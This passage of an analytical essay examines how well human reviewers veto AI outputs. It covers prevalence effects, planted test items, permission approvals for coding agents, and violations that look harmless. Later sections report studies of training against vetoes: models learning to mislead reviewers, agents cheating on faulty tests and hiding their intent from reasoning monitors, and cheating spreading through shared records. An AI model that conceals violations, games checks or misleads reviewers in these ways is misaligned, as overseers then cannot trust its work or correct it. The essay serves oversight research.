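Rarity can also have the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as its examples become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people started calling some of the purple ones blue, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money for staying consistent.

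The last of the seven experiments is unusually close to a veto on text. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments, each about 25 words long. Other people had already rated how acceptable the proposals were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause itching. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, that share fell to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. The experiment is good evidence that borderline cases attract more flags when violations become rarer, but it provides little evidence about misses because each of these students would have seen only about two unethical proposals among the final 48.

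Feedback seems to largely determine whether people become more cautious or widen the category. In the meta-analysis, telling people after every trial whether they were right enlarged the cautious shift by about one standard deviation, although the estimate was imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that most of this feedback confirms a "no", which teaches people that targets are rare. Without this feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make people doubt their idea of the target and accept weaker examples. Summaries after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

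The effect of withholding feedback also depends on the task. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they tend to widen the rare category. In realistic search tasks, withholding feedback has mostly just removed the added reluctance to report rare targets. For example, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested how novices and experts identified cancerous blood cells. Feedback made both groups less willing to call a cell cancerous when such cells were rare, but without it neither group's criterion shifted significantly.

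Judging a short AI answer is like judging an ethics proposal, because the reviewer can see the whole text and has to decide whether it belongs to a category. Checking a long record of an agent's actions is more like searching a suitcase. When violations are rare, the same reviewer could therefore become harsher on borderline answers and still overlook a deleted file in a long record. Ordinary quality control could make reviewers overlook more violations. If an operator tells reviewers after every decision whether they were right, most of that feedback will confirm that they were right to pass the output.

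### Remedies and what they cost

Peltier and Becker report that only one of the seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried reduced misses of rare targets. People did 1,000 searches, with targets in 2% of the images, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 extra searches. Half of the extra images contained a target, and people received feedback on them. Misses in the ordinary searches fell to the level found when targets are common. But the bursts added 40% to the work, and false flags rose while discrimination stayed about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved discrimination. Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off within a few dozen searches.

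Operators can instead plant test items throughout the work. Many countries require this at airports, where software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed 50 such items into 250 searches with a 10% base rate. People found more of the real targets, and false flags stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the items worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

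The planted items mainly helped people find targets that looked like them. When people searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. An operator that plants crude violations may therefore do little to help reviewers catch subtle ones, and it cannot plant a kind of violation that nobody has thought of.

Making violations seem common also requires many planted items. The Twitter researchers' four known violations in every 2,500 tweets could show whether a reviewer was paying attention, but they did little to make violations seem common. An operator would need to add about 10,800 planted violations to 100,000 outputs to raise the apparent base rate from 0.3% to 10%. Raising it to 50% would take 99,400, nearly doubling the number of items to review.

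Where reviewers already receive test items with known answers, the operator can more easily change how often they see violations by changing those items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with feedback, and 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the test items did, people missed fewer but wrongly flagged more healthy cells.

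Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities using the test items, averaged nine people's answers for each image, and then corrected the averages in the same way. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 3% of the healthy ones, even when cancerous cells made up 20% of the test items. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers under the same conditions missed 28% of the cancerous cells. In one example, before the final correction, about three-quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% showed cancer, but a cut-off at 50% would have labelled them all healthy. AI models trained on the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the cancerous cells.

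Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people check every image and a third settles disagreements. In the planted-target method, one person checked each image and used the time saved to check planted targets, which kept the workload equal. In the test with imitation tumours, planting targets probably raised the share of targets found, but false flags almost tripled, to about 20%, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

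Papers disagree about whether double screening reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite Wolfe's 2007 experiments as evidence that it does not, while Kunar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that it does. Chen and Howe explain that a second searcher may not help because the two tend to miss the same targets.

Changing what reviewers believe about their own performance is easier but no better at reducing misses without adding false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. People falsely told they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the supposed average, missed fewer but raised more false alarms. False reports about both misses and false alarms led people to raise more false alarms without missing fewer cancers. Emphasising the medical importance of the task did reduce misses, and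 an operator can do that honestly.

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the low-prevalence effect by making people always pick the item that looked most like the target. This remedy also removes the veto, because people could not reject an image without a target and so made a false choice on every one. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. People could still find the most suspicious item, but rarity affected whether they judged it suspicious enough to be a target.

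### Approving an AI agent's requests

Software agents often ask permission before running a command, so their users make many yes-or-no safety judgements. Anthropic's early post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

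Approval rates alone don't show how carefully users review requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. A 3% rejection rate could come from careful review or from rejecting requests at random, and some rejections have nothing to do with safety.

Planted violations are much more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as violations. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is a plausible explanation, though testers who got through that many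 requests may have been less careful from the start.

The published results don't include how often these testers rejected harmless requests, so we can't tell whether they missed violations because they had trouble telling them from harmless requests or because they were reluctant to reject anything. If they rejected 3% of harmless requests, their d′ would be about 0.8, far below the example reviewer's 2.17. In that case, many of them were probably not reading the requests at all.

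The test may underestimate how well developers do on their own projects, where a bad command could destroy their work. Kunar and colleagues mention evidence that attention may not decline over time in real mammography, perhaps because the people reading the mammograms care about the result. Anthropic also presented the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with its automated check. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

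The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan can be unwelcome without being unsafe, so these rejections are partly judgements of quality, which were supposed to be harder than vetoing violations. But they show that people who click through permission requests will still reject other things they are asked to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people saw only those requests, a larger share would be dangerous and approval would be less routine, but the experiment did not test whether people would then catch more of the dangerous ones.

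## Violations that look harmless to the reviewer

A careful reader would have recognised most of the dangerous commands that users of the coding agent approved. Other violations would get past even a careful reader who was expecting one, because nothing in the output would look wrong to them. The output may only imply its meaning, the reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognise the problem, or the harm may lie outside what the reviewer sees.

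Some violations are only implied. Suppose a policy forbids demeaning people for their nationality, and an AI assistant drafts a job reference that calls an employee "remarkably punctual for someone from her country". The sentence looks like a compliment, and the reader has to infer the insult to everyone else from that country.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, gives the example of advice to check a patient's blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A pharmacist would recognise the danger, but most other people would think the advice was a sensible precaution.

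The harm in a violation may lie outside the item under review. Suppose an AI agent shares a draft budget with a group called "Spring launch", and the policy forbids sending internal documents outside the company. If the group includes a freelance designer, the agent has broken the rule, but the reviewer sees only the group's name.

For violations like these, d′ is zero, so the example reviewer would flag only 5% of them, the same rate as for permitted outputs. To catch half of them, the reviewer would also have to flag half of the permitted outputs.

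### Implied meaning

Researchers usually call hate speech implicit when it contains no slurs or swear words. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write roughly 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be toxic and half harmless, and about 98% of all the statements contained no profanity or slurs. For 792 of the statements, three people each rated the harm from 1 to 5 and guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it.

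In 90.5% of cases, most of the reviewers thought that a human had written the statement. This matters less for vetoes than the reviewers' disagreement about harm, because an operator's reviewers already know that they are reading AI output, and these reviewers gave similar harm ratings whether they imagined a human or an AI author. When the researchers sorted the ratings into non-toxic, ambiguous and toxic, all three reviewers agreed on only 55% of the statements, and kappa was 0.46.

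Hartvigsen and colleagues also report that people labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. The toxic examples appear to be those that the same reviewers had rated as harmful, so the figure would leave out any toxic statement they had failed to recognise, and wouldn't measure the share of toxic statements that reviewers catch.

A smaller test with 250 statements gives a better idea of what reviewers might miss. Reviewers rated 68% of the statements that GPT-3 wrote from toxic prompts as toxic. They may have missed toxicity in the rest, or those statements may have been harmless. When the researchers steered the text towards what an automated toxicity filter would pass, the share rated toxic fell to 40%. The researchers conclude that the steering made the text less toxic, but it may also have made the toxicity harder to notice. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because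 it uses the reviewers' ratings to measure toxicity.

Seeing the whole conversation should make implications easier to recognise. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three fluent speakers of each of six languages judged just under 3,000 Reddit comments in total, shown within threads of four to ten comments. In one thread, somebody asks why Ukrainians think it's okay to join a protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no insult, but the reviewers took it to imply that the refugees were behaving badly.

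Even with this context, kappa for whether a comment was potentially toxic averaged only 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The low figures aren't explained by a shortage of toxic comments, since majorities judged between a third and just over half of the comments in each language potentially toxic. Expertise didn't clearly help either. Experts reviewed the English and Dutch comments, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.32, while students reviewed the other four languages. The wording of the question may be part of the reason, because reviewers had to decide whether a comment "might be" perceived as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative, and people can draw that line in very different places.

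Reviewers who agreed that a comment had a toxic implication often described the implication differently. Kappa was 0.24 for agreement on the kind of claim, such as whether it concerned somebody's behaviour or their inherent qualities. The researchers re-examined 47 English comments and found that many of the differing descriptions were defensible readings and relatively few were mistakes. But they chose comments on which the reviewers had already agreed about toxicity, so their analysis does not explain why one person sees a toxic implication where another sees none. Only that disagreement matters for a veto, because two reviewers who flag the same comment for different reasons still block it.

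The most subtle comments may be missing from these results. To find enough toxic material, Schouten and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of threads that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, classified as toxic, so humans may never have seen implications that were too subtle for GPT-4o to detect.

### Missing knowledge

Some of the best recent evidence on what reviewers miss in AI outputs comes from medicine. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers checked each answer section by section for factual errors. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Where the reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers separately decided whether there was an error.

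On average, a single reviewer caught only 21% of the errors identified by the medical experts and 20% of those identified by the fact-checkers. All three groups of reviewers, including the medical professionals, missed most of the errors. The medical experts found errors in about 40% of the sections that made factual claims, and they reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first reviewers. The experts sometimes counted missing information and bad references, which the original instructions left out. They also read comments explaining why a passage might be wrong, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called nearly everything an error. But any error that both GPT-5 and all the reviewers missed counts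 as correct text, which makes the reviewers look better than they were.

The study also shows that a blind spot shared by reviewers can make a better detector look inaccurate. GPT-5's flags were right 2% of the time when judged only against sections on which the first reviewers were unanimous, and 90% of the time after the medical experts had settled the disputed sections. An operator who trusted the reviewers' labels would have rejected a useful detector for what looked like false alarms.

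A veto usually applies to a whole output, and reviewers who judge the whole can miss errors in the parts. Most of the longer answers that reviewers had rated as fully accurate contained at least one section with an error.

Specialists also miss errors within their own fields. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written reports on questions the researchers had proposed themselves. Each had published in the field, and all knew there were hidden test items. They judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of those claims contained a planted error, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%.

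That accuracy figure puts bounds on how many errors the specialists caught, though it doesn't separate misses from false flags. They judged about 87 claims correctly. At most 23 of those were true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, or 53% to 73%. The errors were recognisable in principle, since the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after they weighed evidence from AI fact-checkers.

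#### Laypeople and experts

Direct comparisons between laypeople and experts are smaller and less conclusive. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed five physicians and ten laypeople answers from three AI models to 30 medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. But the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were, so the study doesn't show that they would have missed harm if asked to look for it.

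An older experiment supports the same worry. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), laypeople rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Four physicians had assessed the accuracy, and an answer could count as low-accuracy if most of them said "maybe", so some of these answers may not have been plainly wrong.

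In *But it sounded confident*, by contrast, participants often, though not always, recognised inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, and inaccuracy affected their trust more than the chatbot's tone did. Laypeople can evidently catch some medical errors, but an operator would need to know which ones, and a single average for "medical errors" doesn't show that.

A policy can supply some of the knowledge a reviewer lacks. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 93.4% of the health summaries passed a general check for false information. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. A reviewer can apply a rule that names the drug and the safe interval just by reading carefully, but needs medical knowledge to apply a broad rule against "dangerous dosing advice". However, someone has to anticipate the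 error to write the specific rule, which becomes harder as AI systems give advice on more subjects.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no offending sentence to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI models on medical cases and found that severe errors were mostly failures to recommend something necessary. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives an example similar to the earlier one about a child's fever. A chatbot explains how to manage a fever without mentioning that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38 degrees needs emergency care. Every sentence in the answer could be correct, and a reviewer who didn't know about the exception would have no reason to look for it.

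### Missing context

Several experiments have compared how people judge the same comments with and without the surrounding conversation. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports one where context changed the label for 5% of 250 comments, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. A reviewer without context would miss the comments that changed to toxic.

Context can also make a comment look more innocent. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compares judgments of 10,000 comments seen in isolation with other people's judgments of the same comments seen with the preceding comment. Overall, the comments seemed less toxic in context. The paper describes this as consistent with the team's earlier experiment, but in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), which reports that experiment, people who saw the context labelled a higher share of comments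 toxic. That paper also points out that increases for some comments and decreases for others may partly cancel out, so a small change in the total can hide many comments whose flags changed.

Reviewers who are given more context may not use it. In preliminary tests for *Toxicity Detection*, people who were shown more of the earlier comments tended to ignore them completely. The researchers therefore showed only the preceding comment and the discussion's title, and asked an extra question about that comment to make people read it. Reviewers of an AI agent's long record might need similar prompting.

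A reviewer of AI advice may lack context about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another AI model rate its safety from 1 to 7. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the rater had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater also received the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, a chronic illness and little support. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose.

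These scores show that the verdict can depend on facts the reviewer doesn't have. They don't show how often human reviewers would miss the problem, because an AI model did the rating. Kempermann and colleagues also added up to five facts about the user to the original question, but this didn't fully close the gap. An operator could collect more information about its users, but they would then have less privacy.

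### Miss rates measured on weaker systems

Whether a reviewer notices a violation depends on both the output and the reviewer. A miss rate measured with one group of reviewers and one mix of violations may therefore not hold if either changes.

As with clear and borderline violations, reviewers catch a smaller share when more violations are hard to see, even if their ability hasn't changed. So a miss rate measured on human posts or a weak model's outputs may not hold for a system that knows more than the reviewer and writes more carefully. Christiano warns of an extreme version of this problem, in which a powerful system's catastrophic actions may look inoffensive. Training on human approval could make the problem worse.

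A stronger system might also break the rules less often. Suppose the example reviewer catches 70% of visible violations and 5% of those that show no sign. If violations fell from 300 to 100 while the share showing no sign rose from a tenth to a half, the number missed would fall from about 110 to about 63. That would be an improvement if all violations did similar damage, but not if the remaining ones were the most harmful, and the operator couldn't tell from the reviewers' flags which was true.

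These studies don't measure how quickly the problem grows as systems get stronger. That would require giving the same reviewers violations from progressively stronger systems, with an independent way to establish which outputs broke the policy. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a model from 2020 and people's own ratings. Huang and colleagues planted known errors but did not compare weaker and stronger systems. The problem plausibly does grow, but an operator cannot apply a standard correction to last year's miss rate.

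### Rules about visible acts

One reply is that the most important rules often concern acts, such as sending money or deleting files, rather than the meaning or quality of a text. A reviewer doesn't need to understand an agent's business strategy to see that it made a payment without permission. The high agreement between reviewers in the earlier phone-agent study supports this.

The reply works best when the rule covers a clearly defined event, and something outside the agent's control records both the event and any permission for it. For example, if payments need approval, software can find every payment without one, and people have to judge only the unclear cases. Expertise matters little here, and a more capable agent can't make an unauthorised payment look authorised unless it can alter the records or the approval process.

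People apply an explicit rule less reliably when the violation resembles ordinary work. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derived safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents, then asked people in 13 language settings whether short texts broke a given rule. Ten people judged each text. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for plain requests, 82.8% for requests reworded to look professional and legitimate, and 72.6% for AI responses close to the boundary of the rule. AI models set the labels, so some mismatches may be the models' mistakes, and the figures don't separate misses from false flags. The texts also described conduct rather than recording an agent's real actions.

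A reviewer may see an act and still miss its harm. For example, a user may allow an agent to tidy a folder without realising that it holds the only copy of a contract. If the agent deleted the contract, the deletion would be recorded as authorised. The operator could require separate approval for every deletion, which would remove the need to judge which files matter, but the user would face many more requests and might stop reading them. Similarly, a ban on unapproved payments would stop an agent from paying a bad invoice on its own, but not from giving the user a plausible but mistaken summary that leads them to approve it.

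## What happens when a system is trained against human vetoes

Some violations are hard to see even though nobody tried to hide them. Training a system on reviewers' flags can increase the share of violations that are hard to see, because those that reviewers miss then receive more reward than those they catch. Whether this happens depends on how the operator uses the flags.

### Measuring, blocking and training

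An operator can use reviewers' flags to estimate how often a finished system breaks a policy. For example, reviewers might check a sample of a health assistant's answers and flag the violations. Any violations they miss make the estimate too low, but don't change how the assistant answers.

The operator can also use flags to block individual outputs. If a reviewer misses a violation, that output gets through, but the system doesn't become more likely to produce similar outputs unless it can retry or keep notes on what worked.

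Using flags in training changes the system itself, because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely. Suppose users give higher ratings to the assistant's answers that break the policy, so that a violation adds one point to the reward, while each flag subtracts five. The example reviewer flags 70% of visible violations but only 5% of violations with no visible sign, the same rate as for permitted answers.

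| Kind of answer | Extra reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible violation | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Violation that shows no sign | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Permitted answer | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The hidden violation scores one point more than the permitted answer, so training favours it. A harsher penalty doesn't help. At 100 points per flag, the totals are −69, −4 and −5, and the hidden violation still scores one point more than the permitted answer. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

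Training against vetoes can teach a system to hide violations only if breaking the rule earns a higher reward and the system sometimes produces a hidden violation by chance, since training can only reinforce what the system does. If users rated rule-breaking answers no higher than permitted ones, training would not favour breaking the rule.

Measurement can also turn into a mild form of training. A developer who builds 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the fewest flags may have picked the safest version, or the one whose violations are hardest to see.

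### A limit on average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people approve of. Asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would approve of.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained separate models for helpfulness and harm. Reviewers labelled each answer safe or harmful, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harm labels and harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, C, whose score is positive for answers it classes as harmful and negative for those it classes as safe.

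Ideally, training would maximise the average reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so the researchers limited the average cost instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d demands a wider margin of safety. To enforce the limit, training maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

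The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm. While the average cost is over the limit, the price rises and harmful answers lose the system more reward. Once the average is within the limit, the price falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives a rule for changing the price:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × excess cost

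Here α sets the step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 over the limit, λ rises to about 1.22. If the next average is 1 under the limit, λ falls to about 1.08.

A limit on the average cost allows individual answers to exceed it. With d at zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one with a cost of 9, so the limit does not rule out a single disastrous answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace this limit, one with a high-confidence guarantee and the other with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. But a stricter limit still covers only the harm the cost model can measure. If reviewers label a harmful answer safe, the cost model learns to give such answers a low cost.

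Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds, each with newly generated answers and fresh labels. From the second round on, researchers also searched for questions that provoked harmful answers. The share of answers that reviewers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large drop in the harm that reviewers could see, but neither figure would include any kind of harm they consistently missed.

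The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful answers also fell, from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The remaining violations may have been harder to recognise, but the questions had also become more provocative, which would have changed the test.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent an AI agent from causing even one catastrophe, including while it was learning. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game and checked each move before it took effect. If a move was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty, so the veto helped train it.

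After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over, and the agent kept learning at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set the classifier to flag readily, accepting false flags to avoid misses.

"Trial without Error" uses catastrophes that a person could recognise and prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

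With oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The classifier used in Pong also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The veto therefore worked for this simple rule even on an agent trained to break it.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophes were more varied and the agent could score more by breaking the rule. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where it can score more than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die through random exploration. The classifier missed it, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

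The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. At the lowest rate, an agent still dies about 100 times in every million frames.

A person watching the screen would have recognised the new kind of death immediately. The classifier missed it because it had learned from a small and partly mislabelled sample, a problem that better labels could largely fix. The researchers could also see that something was wrong because the game records every lost life, whereas an operator looking for bad medical advice has no equivalent record.

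#### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but whose moves nobody blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them entirely in any of the games.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting forbidden moves mainly because of forgetting. Even after it had mastered the game, its chance of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. It sometimes had to cause a catastrophe to relearn to avoid them. The rate fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning. If an operator removes the block because the system has stopped attempting violations, the violations may therefore return.

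#### Why watching becomes more expensive

The time a person must spend watching is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Since ρ is the inverse of the base rate, 166 corresponds to a base rate of 0.6%.

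Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous work, or nearly a year at eight hours a day. The classifier would have learned only one task, which is to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

Successful training makes violations rarer, so people have to review more of the agent's behavior to find each new example. They are also more likely to miss violations when they are rare, which the formula doesn't account for. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person back only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. The second method saves time only if the software that decides when to call doesn't miss a new kind of catastrophe.

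### Labels at the edge of the rule

The fan-fiction project also trained a classifier to imitate people's flags, and its records show how good those flags were. Ziegler and colleagues gave reviewers a fairly precise rule, which was to flag a new sentence if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Two people labelled each test example, and a more trusted reviewer settled any disagreement.

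The first two reviewers disagreed on only 0.39% of about 100,000 ordinary examples. About 2.4% of the examples contained injuries, which works out to a kappa of roughly 0.92, far higher than the figures for hate speech. But reviewers disagreed on 10.2% of the examples that people wrote to get past the classifier.

The writers were trying to fool the classifier, but human reviewers also disagreed about their examples. Each example had to contain an injury and get a low score from the classifier, and many writers managed this with borderline cases. A system that learns to lower the same kind of score might also produce more borderline cases, where reviewers are least consistent.

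89% of the training examples had only one labeller, so nobody was likely to notice a mistake. Because of a miscommunication, reviewers of the test examples had no "unsure" option, so many borderline sentences counted as injuries. Some of the classifier's apparent misses on the adversarial examples may therefore not have been clear violations.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler reported that the project had fallen well short of its goal. In about 40 minutes, a colleague had produced an explicit description of a death that the classifier rated as only 0.10% likely to be an injury. Ziegler suspected that the extra training had mostly taught the classifier to recognise telltale signs of one style of attack. He recommended retraining it often on small batches of fresh examples, and asking people to look for the worst failures instead of the ones with the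 lowest scores.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Retraining on fresh labels helps if the classifier is wrong and the reviewers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could also make the people judging the answers more likely to be wrong.

The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which approximated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

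People then judged the models' answers from before and after training. The 35 reviewers for the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten programming students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The next table shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
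|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that the programming students caught fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. The example reviewer's catch rate started at almost the same level, and a drop to 52.1% would raise that reviewer's misses from 90 to 144 out of 300 violations.

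The change arose because the wrong answers had become more convincing. Carelessness doesn't explain it, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. Reviewers are also unlikely to have changed their standards, because they judged answers from both versions of the model without knowing which was which.

The models learned from stand-ins for human approval, not from these reviewers' verdicts, but what they learned also misled the reviewers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

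The experiment used small models by today's standards, and the reviewers judged whether answers were correct, not whether they broke a written policy. A reviewer checking whether a program deletes files without permission might do much better. The result applies most directly to rules that require similar judgement, such as a ban on misleading medical advice.

### Concealment and imitation since 2025

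*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises two more recent studies that found concealment in AI agents that cheat on their tasks. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor could detect cheating by reading coding agents' written reasoning. When training also rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only the final actions, and that the concealed cheating carries over to new tasks.

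In the first result, the monitor was useful while it only observed the system, but became less informative once its verdicts affected the reward. An operator can protect some of its evidence by keeping certain checks out of training, but the system then can't learn from those checks.

Vaid also found that vetoed behaviour can spread without further training. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest program could not pass this test, and the instructions forbade the kind of cheating needed to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

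In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. The veto stopped the original cheats from being accepted but left them where other agents could read them. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so the rejected cheat may have been the only example of code that could pass it.

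If the share of agents attempting a violation rises from 7% to 34%, a reviewer with a constant miss rate lets through about five times as many violations. The two percentages come from different experiments, so this is only a rough guide. Removing vetoed outputs from shared records seems a sensible precaution, because agents with nothing in the record rarely cheated unless they were told in the instructions that passing the visible tests meant acceptance.

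Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest agent's warning and two after a second warning. Cheating didn't always spread, even without warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the largest networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. All the experiments used programming tasks and an AI reviewer, so they don't show how agents would respond to human vetoes in other work.

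### The nearest unblocked strategy

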